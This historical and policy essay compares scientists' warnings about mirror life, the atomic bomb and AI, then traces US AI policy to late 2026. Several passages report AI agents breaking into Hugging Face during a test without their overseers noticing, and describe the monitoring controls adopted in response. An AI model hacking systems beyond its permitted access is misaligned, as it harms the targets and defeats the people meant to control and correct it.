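Opponents of a ban think it would come too early and stop too much. The essay *Mirror Life* describes the argument of a researcher named Zhu, who compares halting the work now to banning alternating current before electrification. Mirror-image molecules resist breakdown in the body and may make good drugs. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image copy of the machine cells use to make proteins, would make such molecules much easier to produce. Both sides can agree not to build a mirror bacterium but still disagree about building a mirror ribosome. WHO's *Q&A on mirror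 biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists regard the ribosome as the red line, because it is a step towards a living mirror cell.

By mid-2026, governments had mostly studied mirror life. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* briefed the US Congress on possible oversight within weeks of the warning, and Britain had its research note. The World Health Organization published its questions and answers in February 2026. In March, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus.

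Binding rules came more slowly. Particle.news' *Scientists Renew Push to Ban 'Mirror Life' Research After New Warning* reports that John Glass, a synthetic biologist, called in the *Financial Times* for laws against making mirror organisms. Yet in *Will government agencies in the U.S., EU, or UK classify mirror biology*, a question that closed to forecasts in July 2026, the RAND Forecasting Initiative still treated it as open whether the U.S., EU or UK would place the research under special oversight by the end of 2030.

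### What made restraint possible

| Case | Actors | Did the warners control the work? | Military value | Verification | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Dozens of laboratories | Largely | Not obvious to most biologists | Easy in practice, because results had to be published | Some months of research |
| American germ weapons, 1969 | One government | No | Low for a nuclear power | Not needed for a unilateral decision | Little |
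| Germ-weapon treaty, 1972 | Many governments, two of them crucial | No | Low to Nixon, higher to Soviet leaders | Very hard, and the treaty had no inspectors | Little for the United States |
| Atomic control, 1946 | Mainly two governments | No | Very high | Very hard without intrusive inspection | The American monopoly, or a Soviet bomb |
| Mirror life, 2024 onwards | Few laboratories now, perhaps many later | Largely, for now | Probably low, since it would endanger its owner | Uncertain, as useful drug research overlaps with it | Little for the organism, more for its parts |

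Having few actors did not help much, since two governments failed to agree in 1946 while dozens of laboratories agreed in 1974. The outcome seems to have depended more on what an actor could gain by breaking the agreement, and whether it could keep the gain secret. The biologists' pause held without inspectors because a biologist who ignored it wanted credit for a discovery, and could get it only by publishing the evidence. The germ weapons treaty, which also had no inspectors, did not hold because a government that secretly built the weapons lost nothing by keeping quiet.

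Restraint came faster when the scientists asking for it controlled the work. Berg's group could start the pause by stopping their own experiments, but Bohr could only ask, because the bomb he had helped to build belonged to two governments. Scientists who don't control the work need officials who already doubt the weapon, as Laird did in 1969. They can then argue, as Meselson did, that their country is safer without it whatever its rivals do. That argument can't be made for every technology, and it would not have persuaded Soviet leaders to forgo the atomic bomb in 1946.

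Mirror life resembles gene splicing more than the atomic bomb, so a voluntary agreement has a fair chance of holding at first. But the scientists of 2024 want a ban with no end date, whereas Berg asked for a seven-month pause. Over decades, better tools will let more laboratories attempt the work, and the people who signed the warning will control a smaller share of that work. Funders and governments would find it easiest to agree on rules before then, while few careers or companies depend on the research.

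A weapon's low military value also does not guarantee that governments will leave it alone. Germ weapons were of little use to the Soviet Union, which had thousands of nuclear warheads, but its leaders still funded them when a distinguished biologist told them they should. Governments that want to prevent mirror life therefore need to watch for scientists who present it to defence ministries as an opportunity, as well as for the laboratories that could build it.

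## Judging the warner afterwards: regret and responsibility

Scientists who have warned a government often have to say, years later, whether they regret it, and people cite their answers as evidence that the warning was right or wrong. But "regret" can mean at least three things. A person may feel sorrow at the outcome, even of a decision they would make again. They may think the decision was wrong given what they knew at the time. Or they may think the decision was right but that they should have acted differently later, for example by leaving or speaking out.

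### What Einstein said

Einstein's best-known statement appeared in *Newsweek* in March 1947. *Einstein Feared a Nazi Atom Bomb* (Lipscombe, 2019) quotes him as saying that if he had known the Germans would not succeed in producing an atomic bomb, he "would never have lifted a finger". The American Museum of Natural History gives the ending as "I would have done nothing". CounterPunch's *Einstein's Atomic Regrets* has him saying he would not have "moved a finger", and credits the remark to his 1950 book *Out of My Later Years*. The exact words are therefore uncertain, but all three versions contain the same condition. Nobody knew in 1939 that the Germans would fail, so Einstein was expressing sorrow at how things turned out, not saying that he had decided badly.

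His fullest account in his own words is an essay for the Japanese magazine *Kaizo*, *On My Participation In The Atom Bomb Project* (Einstein, 1952). In it he defended his decision to sign. He wrote that he had been well aware of the danger to all mankind if the experiments succeeded, but that the Germans might be working on the same problem with a good chance of success, and he "did not see any other way out". He added that opposing particular weapons was hopeless as long as nations prepared for war, and that only the abolition of war would help.

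The strongest statement against the letter, and the closest to a judgement that the decision was wrong, is second-hand. In November 1954, five months before Einstein died, the chemist Linus Pauling visited him in Princeton and later that day wrote down what Einstein had said. The Jerusalem Post's *This Week in History* quotes Einstein as calling his signing of the letter the "one great mistake in my life". But Pauling's note goes on to say that there was some justification, because the Germans might have made the bomb. Leaving that out makes Einstein's mixed judgement look like unqualified regret. The note also says the letter recommended that atom bombs be made, which it did not, so either Einstein or Pauling was summarising loosely. Still, because Pauling wrote the note the same day, it is better evidence than most recollections. The biographer Neffe, in *Albert Einstein and the Atomic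 Bomb*, writes that Einstein regretted the letter more than any other step in his life, which fits the note better than the essay.

*Einstein and Szilard in Princeton* (Lanouette, 2011) reports an even more sweeping remark that Szilard remembered Einstein making soon after the bombing of Japan. Einstein told him that the ancient Chinese were right, that nobody can foresee the results of what they do and the only wise course is to take no action at all. Szilard's notes of this conversation are dated 18 April 1955, the day Einstein died and nearly ten years after the conversation. The remark would be useless as a rule, since keeping quiet about a German bomb would also have had unforeseeable results. Einstein did not follow it himself. In 1946 he became chairman of a committee of scientists that campaigned against nuclear war.

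### Szilard and the bomb's builders

Szilard's regret about the bomb began before he warned anyone in Washington. In March 1939, he and Walter Zinn saw flashes on a screen that showed fission was releasing neutrons, and he later said he went home with little doubt that the world was headed for grief. On the day of Hiroshima, he wrote to his future wife, Gertrud Weiss, that using the bomb against Japan was one of the greatest blunders in history. Lanouette reports that he also felt relief, because he could finally talk to politicians and the public about an arms race. None of this means he thought he should have kept quiet in 1939.

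In Szilard's short story *My Trial as a War Criminal* (1949), the Soviet Union defeats the United States with germ weapons and puts him on trial for his part in the atomic bomb. He offers his warnings of 1945 in his defence. Fiction is poor evidence of what its author believed, but Szilard evidently took the charge against himself seriously.

Oppenheimer felt sorrow about the bomb but stood by the decision to build it, a position that is easy to misread because his dramatic statements are so well known. He called the bomb "an evil thing" in an address in Philadelphia in November 1945, not in a speech at Los Alamos that October, as Nautilus reports. His line from the Bhagavad Gita, "Now I am become Death", is his later account of what he thought during the first test. *Time* printed a version in 1948, and he repeated it on television in 1965. The story that he told Truman he had blood on his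 hands comes mainly from Truman, who told it in more than one form. In a 1947 lecture, Oppenheimer said that physicists had "known sin". But in Tokyo in 1960 he told reporters that he did not regret his part in the bomb's technical success, though he did not claim to feel good about it.

Teller regretted much less. He defended his work on the hydrogen bomb until he died in 2003. He was ashamed only of not having circulated Szilard's petition, a regret about what he did in July 1945 rather than in 1939.

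Several others also regretted their later actions more than their initial ones. Peierls wrote in his memoir *Bird of Passage* (1985) that scientists should have insisted on more discussion with military and political leaders, though he doubted it would have changed much. Eugene Rabinowitch, a member of Franck's group, wrote to the *New York Times* in 1971 that he had lain awake before Hiroshima wondering whether to tell the American public about the bomb through a newspaper. He now thought he would have been right to do so.

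Rabinowitch was writing in support of Daniel Ellsberg, who had just given the press a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Ellsberg described how badly he and his RAND colleagues had misjudged Soviet strength when they believed in the missile gap. But the regret he repeated most often was that he hadn't released documents in 1964 or 1965, before the war in Vietnam grew, and he urged officials with similar evidence not to wait as he had.

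Rotblat is the clearest case of a scientist who faulted his original reasoning. In his 1985 essay, he called his hope of deterring Hitler a folly, because if Hitler had had a bomb, he would probably have ordered the destruction of London from his bunker whatever the retaliation. Rotblat said he saw this with hindsight, but his argument depends on Hitler's character, which was already well known when Rotblat joined the project.

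### Hinton and Bengio

Einstein, who never worked on the bomb, regretted his warning to a government. Hinton and Bengio, who helped develop AI before they began warning about it, have instead expressed regret about their research. The outcome they fear has not happened.

When Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely, he told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. After he won a Nobel Prize in October 2024, he said he felt no guilt, because he had not done anything he knew to be wrong at the time. He did regret that his work might turn out badly, though he would do it again in the same circumstances.

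Bengio told the BBC in May 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work and would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop. Like Einstein's remark to *Newsweek*, this depends on a fact he did not have at the time. But that August he criticised how he had used what he already knew, writing that he had come across the arguments about catastrophic risk years earlier and had not taken them seriously enough, partly because researchers want to feel good about their work.

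An apology can express sympathy without admitting fault. In September 2026 Nautilus quoted David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, telling people who were just learning of the danger how sorry he was. He was sympathising with them and didn't say he had made a mistake.

| Who | Sorrow at the outcome | Decision wrong on what was known | Should have acted differently later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | Yes | Perhaps, in 1954, with a justification attached | No clear statement |
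| Szilard | Yes | No clear statement | No clear statement |
| Oppenheimer | Yes | No | No clear statement |
| Teller | Little | No | Yes, over the petition |
| Peierls | Not the point of his remark | No | Yes |
| Rabinowitch | Yes | No clear statement | Yes |
| Rotblat | Yes | Yes, about deterrence | He left |
| Ellsberg | Yes | He thought the belief mistaken | Yes |
| Hinton | Yes, at what may happen | No | No clear statement |
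| Bengio | Yes, at what may happen | Partly | Yes, he should have acted sooner |

The nearly empty middle column doesn't show that the decisions were sound. People judge their own reasoning kindly and find it easier to regret the state of the world than to admit a mistake.

### Moral luck

We judge people partly by results that depended on chance, even though most people think we should blame or praise someone only for what they could control. Philosophers call this moral luck, a term Bernard Williams introduced in a 1976 exchange with Thomas Nagel. One of Nagel's examples is Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who in 1938 agreed to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. If Hitler had died of a heart attack soon afterwards, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, but few people would now know his name.

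Suppose, purely for illustration, that a well-informed person in August 1939 would have given Germany a 20 per cent chance of building a bomb during the coming war. In one out of five futures, Germany gets close and people praise Einstein for his foresight. In the other four, his letter looks needless, though he signed it for the same reasons. We can infer from his remark to *Newsweek* that he was living in one of those four, but not whether 20 per cent was a fair estimate or whether it justified the letter. According to Szilard, Einstein knew in 1939 that it might be a false alarm and was willing to take responsibility for raising it. Szilard thought this was unusual because scientists are so afraid of making fools of themselves.

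Einstein's sorrow also depended on his letter having had an effect. Lanouette notes that Einstein said after the war he had really only been a mailbox, and Wellerstein concludes that nobody can directly credit or blame him for the bomb. If that is right, Einstein had two pieces of luck. Germany's failure made his warning look mistaken, and the British report that led to the Manhattan Project made it largely irrelevant. Someone who does little to cause a disaster may still feel worse about it than a bystander would, which Williams called agent-regret. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think less of the driver if he felt no worse than a passer-by.

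But luck does not excuse a failure to consider what was foreseeable. Although nobody could know in 1939 that Germany would fail to build a bomb, anyone could have foreseen that a government which got one might use it on a country other than Germany. Within months, Frisch and Peierls wrote that such a weapon would probably kill large numbers of civilians. A critic of Einstein's letter would do better to ask why the possibility of its use elsewhere was left out than to point out that Hitler never got a bomb.

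### What scientists owe

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, thought scientists had no special responsibility to society. In *Scientists and Social Responsibility* (1947), he argued that a scientist usually cannot foresee the uses of a discovery and has no particular power over them, while society can control them through its ordinary institutions. He thought that making scientists responsible instead would leave them less time and freedom for the research society wanted from them. He wrote that imposing an unwanted responsibility on them meant accepting "the right of the stupid to exploit the bright".

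Bridgman thought that scientists could take part in politics but had no duty as scientists to do so. In February 1939, he announced in *Science* that he would no longer show his apparatus to citizens of totalitarian states or discuss his experiments with them. He regarded this as his own choice. On his view, Szilard was free to warn Roosevelt in 1939 and to petition Truman in 1945, but would have done nothing wrong as a scientist by spending both summers on physics.

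But society cannot control a danger it has not heard of. In the summer of 1939, very few people understood what a chain reaction might do, and if they had all exercised their right to say nothing, the institutions Bridgman relied on could not have acted. Teller partly answered this objection in a letter to Szilard in July 1945. He wrote that the accident of having worked out the bomb should not give scientists a voice in how the government used it, but he also thought their only hope was to get the facts to the public.

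Others held that knowledge creates a duty to warn. Pauling (1945) told an audience in Hollywood that November that scientists understood the significance of the atomic bomb better than anyone else. A year later Einstein gave a different reason, saying that his committee's work came from the "heavy responsibility" physicists had taken on by creating the bomb (reprinted in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein*). Pauling's reason covers anyone who understands the danger, including scientists who never worked on the bomb, while Einstein's covers the people who made it.

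By Pauling's standard, Szilard had to tell somebody who could act in 1939, and in 1945 he had to tell officials what they did not know, above all that the secret would not last. He did both, the second when he saw Byrnes in May. The duty does not extend to predicting whether Japan would surrender, because understanding neutrons does not help anyone do that. The standard also leaves open what a scientist should do when officials have listened and disagreed. Rabinowitch eventually decided that he should have told the public, which would have meant breaking the law in wartime.

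Rotblat wanted scientists to answer for the uses of their work as well as for what they said about it. In his Nobel Peace Prize lecture in 1995 and a 1999 article in *Science*, he attacked the idea that science is neutral and that scientists are not responsible for how it is applied. He wanted young scientists to take an oath, like the one doctors take, not to use their training to harm people. On this view, Szilard could warn Roosevelt in 1939, but he would share responsibility for whatever the government did with the work he asked it to support, and he should have stopped working on the bomb by the spring of 1945 at the latest.

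Szilard stayed at the Chicago laboratory until after the war. He could say that staying let him help with the Franck Report and the petition, whereas Rotblat left in silence and changed nobody's mind. Neither man affected the decision, so we cannot tell from the results which of them was right. A more general objection to Rotblat's view is that it can make people responsible for things they did not control. Szilard did not choose Hiroshima as a target, and he tried to prevent the attack. If he is still responsible for it, so is nearly everyone who published on fission, and calling him responsible no longer distinguishes his role from Groves's.

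The philosopher Heather Douglas takes a position between Bridgman's and Rotblat's. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), she argues that scientists have the same basic duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent. Recklessness means knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence means creating one without noticing when you should have noticed. Being a scientist does not remove this duty, but it does affect what a person should have noticed, because we expect a physicist to foresee what other competent physicists would. Scientists could ask somebody else to think about these risks for them, but then they would have to let that person supervise their research and lose the freedom that Bridgman wanted to protect.

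Her standard applies to Szilard at both dates. In 1939 he had to weigh the risk of a German bomb against the foreseeable risks of an American one. He weighed the first carefully and seems to have thought little about the second. He later wrote that he and his colleagues began to worry about what the United States might do to other countries only in 1945, when they stopped worrying about what Germany might do to them. Giving the warning was still reasonable because Hitler was about to start a war, but ignoring what his own side might do was an omission, even if a common one.

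By 1945 the German danger had gone, and with it the main reason for accepting the other risks. Continuing without reconsidering would have been reckless. Szilard did reconsider, and in March he asked Einstein to write to Roosevelt for him again. Given what he knew, he met the standard, a few months later than Rotblat did. Of the four views, this one fits the case best, because under it Szilard had a duty at each stage without being responsible for Truman's decision. But it doesn't specify how much risk is unreasonable, and Arthur Compton, who had also weighed the matter, favoured using the bomb.

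### What to write down beforehand

A warner who writes down the reasons for a warning when giving it makes it easier to separate a bad decision from bad luck later. Einstein had to explain his letter from memory in 1947, 1952 and 1954, and people still argue over which version he meant. The note can be private, so it need not cost the warner a hearing. It should carry a date, and somebody trustworthy should keep a copy. Szilard's might have looked like this:

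- **Reasons.** German physicists know what we know, and Germany has stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines. If Germany alone has the bomb, nothing will deter Hitler from using it.
- **Conditions.** I am supporting this work to deter Germany. If the government wants the bomb for anything else, I will have to decide again whether to help.
- **What would end my support.** Germany surrenders, or two separate inquiries find that it has no plant to make the material.
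- **Who will tell me.** A named person with access to the intelligence, whom I will ask every six months.

The last line would have been the hardest to keep, since the Army did not share its intelligence with people like Szilard. But he would have learned of Germany's surrender from the newspapers. If an official had refused to answer him, that would also have given him some idea of how much say he still had.

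Such a note is not binding, and its author can change it. Someone in 1939 might reasonably have written that they would also support using the bomb to end a different war, as many of Szilard's colleagues later did. The advantage is that the author has to decide before the work becomes absorbing. Feynman said he forgot to think again about why he had joined, and a note with a date for rereading it might have reminded him.

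## Warnings about AI and what governments have done with them, 2023 to 2026

Most warnings about AI have been public, unlike Szilard and Einstein's private warning to President Roosevelt. Several came from the heads of AI companies. The table lists the main warnings and proposals since 2023 and what governments did afterwards, though not necessarily because of them.

| Date | Warning or proposal | Request | What governments did next |
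|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months | No government imposed a pause |
| May 2023 | A one-sentence statement on extinction | Treat the risk as a global priority | Britain set up a testing institute and held a summit. The United States imposed reporting rules, then revoked them |
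| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* | Guard AI companies against spies, and prepare for a government project | No direct response |
| November 2024 | Report of the US–China commission | Fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach general intelligence first | The Genesis Mission of November 2025, which has a different aim |
| July 2026 | A letter from employees of AI companies | Create means of slowing development deliberately | None by early December, though a Senate draft would let officials block unsafe models |
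| September 2026 | Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Put outside evaluators inside companies, coordinate the pace of development, and cooperate with other countries | The White House Accord, a US–China dialogue and the Super Intelligence Force |

### A pause letter and a testing institute

The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published the pause letter on 22 March 2023. The signatories included Bengio and Elon Musk, who had just registered a new AI company, xAI. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop by themselves. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Berg's group could start a pause in 1974 by stopping its own experiments, but few of the 2023 signatories were running the training they wanted stopped.

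Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of all three companies signed, as did Hinton and Bengio. The statement was easier to sign because it contained no specific demands.

Britain responded first. Its government had announced a taskforce on large AI models on 13 March, nine days before the pause letter. In April the government gave the taskforce £100 million, largely to help the country build and adopt such models. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently written against a race to "God-like AI", as chairman. Under him the taskforce concentrated on studying the dangers, with Bengio among its advisers. The warnings probably changed the taskforce's job, though they did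 not create the taskforce. It became the AI Safety Institute that November.

The institute was launched at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also backed a report on the science, led by Bengio. The leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, but the agreement was voluntary, and nobody accepted a limit on what to build.

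In the same week, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The new British government kept its predecessor's institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

### Calls for a national project

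OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and he published his essay in June. He thought it plausible that AI would match human researchers by 2027, with superintelligence soon after. He also thought Chinese spies could easily steal the AI companies' models, and he expected the American government to take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028. Like Frisch and Peierls, he warned of a dangerous technology and recommended building it before an adversary did. He wrote that the few hundred people who saw what was coming might be remembered like Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller. He later started a fund that invests in AI.

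That November, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose members are chosen by congressional leaders, recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" such AI (quoted in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The commission advises Congress on China, so it could have reached this view without reading Aschenbrenner.

In February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". That November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Under the mission, the Energy Department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, so that AI can speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. The mission does not take over any company, and it does not aim at general intelligence, so the government adopted the commission's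 comparison but not its main recommendation.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The employees who wrote in July 2026 asked for a means of slowing development, whereas the signatories of 2023 had asked for a pause. A government can create such a means and never use it, but a pause takes effect at once. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September Coxon issued his warning as he resigned from Anthropic, and days later Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published his essay. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators whatever other companies did, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Hinton also briefed Congress.

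On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, with internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding.

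The companies and the government agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are due and a committee of independent directors should have met to review compliance.

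The Accord comes closest to meeting Amodei's first request, though an auditor hired by the company is a weaker check than an evaluator who works inside it and answers to someone else. The published terms set deadlines but don't limit how fast a company can train its next model. They don't cover Amodei's second request, coordination on pace, or provide the means requested in the July letter.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* (2026), it is to coordinate the federal effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World", and to protect the interests of all Americans. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* names its four leaders:

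- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and was previously a partner in a venture capital firm.

Carter (2026) adds in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. None of the six members is an AI researcher.

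STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, says the Force has 120 days to examine risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. If the count began on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The Force is also to review how companies report breaches and hacks. Unlike Roosevelt's Uranium Committee, it has a deadline, but its question is just as broad. Its report will be more useful if it names a result, such as a particular kind of incident or test failure, that would require the government to act.

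The Force's purpose also differs from that of the July letter. Its members were appointed to keep the United States in the lead, so if they concluded that slowing down was necessary, they would have to recommend something that might end that lead. Clayton has told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high".

The Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a memorandum of 13 October that focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. The memorandum also includes a request for advice on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The focus on misuse would help against someone who steals a model or uses it for fraud, but the summary does not mention a model that escapes its developer's control.

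Terminology is another difficulty. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Gulf News reports that, for now, the new term keeps the statutory definition of AI. Hinton and Bengio use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond the best humans, but a federal agency may now use it for a program that sorts post. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and his bill will need its own definition to avoid banning such programs too.

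### Bills in Congress and talks with China

The most developed bill in the House began as a draft by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on 4 June that the draft would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Trahan and Obernolte introduced the bill as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it applies only to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden had used.

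In November Trahan outlined a stronger version that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that this version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

The Senate draft goes further in restricting AI. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on 14 September that negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let officials block unsafe models. The Senate draft, too, would override state laws.

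Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, they would still need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to work on AI bills and investigate serious incidents.

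The talks with China have also produced little so far, though they began unusually early. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the US and China would hold a first meeting by November. On 10 November, Bessent said the two governments expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi Jinping called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

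An alert channel does not limit anyone's research. But these governments are talking before anyone has built superintelligence in Hinton's sense. Bohr asked for similarly early talks, before an atomic bomb existed, and never got them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts fear new American restrictions on AI chips could strain relations again.

### How much followed from the scientists

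At least four things could explain the American response in 2026: the scientists' warnings, the summer's incidents, lobbying by companies, and rivalry with China. The administration's position had changed since February 2025, when Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Nineteen months later he backed a safety accord. Company lobbying and rivalry with China were present at both dates, so neither easily explains why the position changed, though they may explain why it changed only slightly.

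The incidents are a better explanation for the accord, because scientists had been warning of extinction since 2023 without getting one from Trump. By 31 December the companies are to announce how they will introduce internal controls, including monitoring to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The behaviour this is meant to prevent is close to what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The Force's review of hacks and breaches also suggests that the incidents led to the accord.

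Yet the effects of the incidents and the warnings are hard to separate. One official might see an AI agent that hacks a company as a security problem, while another might see it as the first sign of a loss of control, an interpretation scientists had already supplied. The letter, the resignation and Amodei's essay also came in the same few months as the incidents. The Accord came eleven weeks after the July break-in and only 17 days after Amodei's essay. If it had followed the break-in within days, we could give the warnings less credit.

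Scientists' influence is clearest in the bills. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Sanders told the Senate that many of the world's most knowledgeable people say we cannot control this technology, an argument he could not have made without scientists. They had less influence on the FRONTIER Act, because its first draft came before both the July letter and the break-in. However, the audits that Trahan added later target recursive self-improvement, one of the dangers researchers had stressed.

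Voters were a fifth influence. An Associated Press poll in September found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. But people oppose data centres for their use of electricity and water as well as for the AI they run, and the exit poll question combined the two subjects, so the result does not show how many voters were persuaded by Hinton.

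Industry lobbying has had mixed results. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In 2026 the governor of Connecticut signed a broad AI law that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had asked him to veto. Companies did better with the President, who in December 2025 ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The Accord is voluntary, which fits the policy the President and the industry already preferred.

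The administration mentions rivalry with China in nearly everything it says about the Force, but its trade policy was less consistent. In December 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and in November the government tightened some of its rules. A government that truly believed it was in a race like the one feared in 1939 would hardly have offered its rival scarce chips. Rivalry may therefore have been more a reason to avoid limits than to pursue any particular programme.

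### The critics of the warnings

LeCun mainly objects that the danger is too distant to regulate. He thinks that language models lack the understanding and planning that superintelligence would need, and that engineers will make more capable systems safe as they build them. He has compared rules for superhuman AI to demanding rules for jet airliners in 1925. The analogy depends on engineers being able to learn from failures. A jet engine failure can kill the people on one aircraft, but investigators can examine the wreckage. Hinton and Bengio fear an AI failure that nobody could correct afterwards.

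The Hugging Face break-in gives some support to both sides. People discovered it, contained the agents and published reports, which is how LeCun expects safety to improve. But the researchers running the test did not notice it at the time.

LeCun also argues that these fears benefit large firms. In October 2023 he accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of trying to control the regulation of their own industry. Andrew Ng, who helped found Google Brain, made a similar charge. Rules that require expensive tests and licences could shut out smaller competitors and developers who give their models away.

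This charge does not fit the American bills very well. The FRONTIER Act would exempt everyone who trains below 10²⁶ operations, so its costs would fall on the largest companies. The tech industry's trade group has mostly fought to override state laws, which would reduce regulation. The Accord is easier to criticise on these grounds, because its signatories include the companies it is meant to monitor, and they choose their own auditors. It puts no burden on small rivals, but it could give the large firms a reason to argue that no law is needed.

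Other critics think that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of large language models, made this argument in their 2023 reply to the pause letter, pointing to exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power. A government can work on both present harms and the risk of extinction, though a legislature has limited time. In its March framework, the White House asked Congress to deal with children's safety, electricity prices, intellectual property and censorship, which are concerns that do not depend on a belief in superintelligence.

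### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and that the government needs space and time to deal with what advanced AI might do. But she finds one analogy useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She thinks both arrangements give one person too much power. The company head's position is harder to defend, since voters did not elect Altman or Amodei.

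Private ownership is the most obvious difference between AI and the atomic bomb. The American government paid for the bomb, owned it and could stop work on it by ending a contract. It has to restrain AI companies through laws they can lobby against or agreements they can decline. But in 1939 fission research belonged to universities, not the government, and Einstein expected private donors to pay for much of the next stage. Officials can also control what AI companies need without owning the companies, as they already do with advanced chips.

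Safe and dangerous uses are harder to separate for AI than for nuclear weapons. A bomb has few uses besides destruction, but the same AI model may help a chemist find a drug or a poison. Gibbons quotes two other writers who see no nuclear equivalent to releasing such a capability to the public. The planners of 1946 faced a milder version of this problem when they tried to separate safe reactors from dangerous plants, and the "denatured" fuel they relied on proved to be a weak safeguard.

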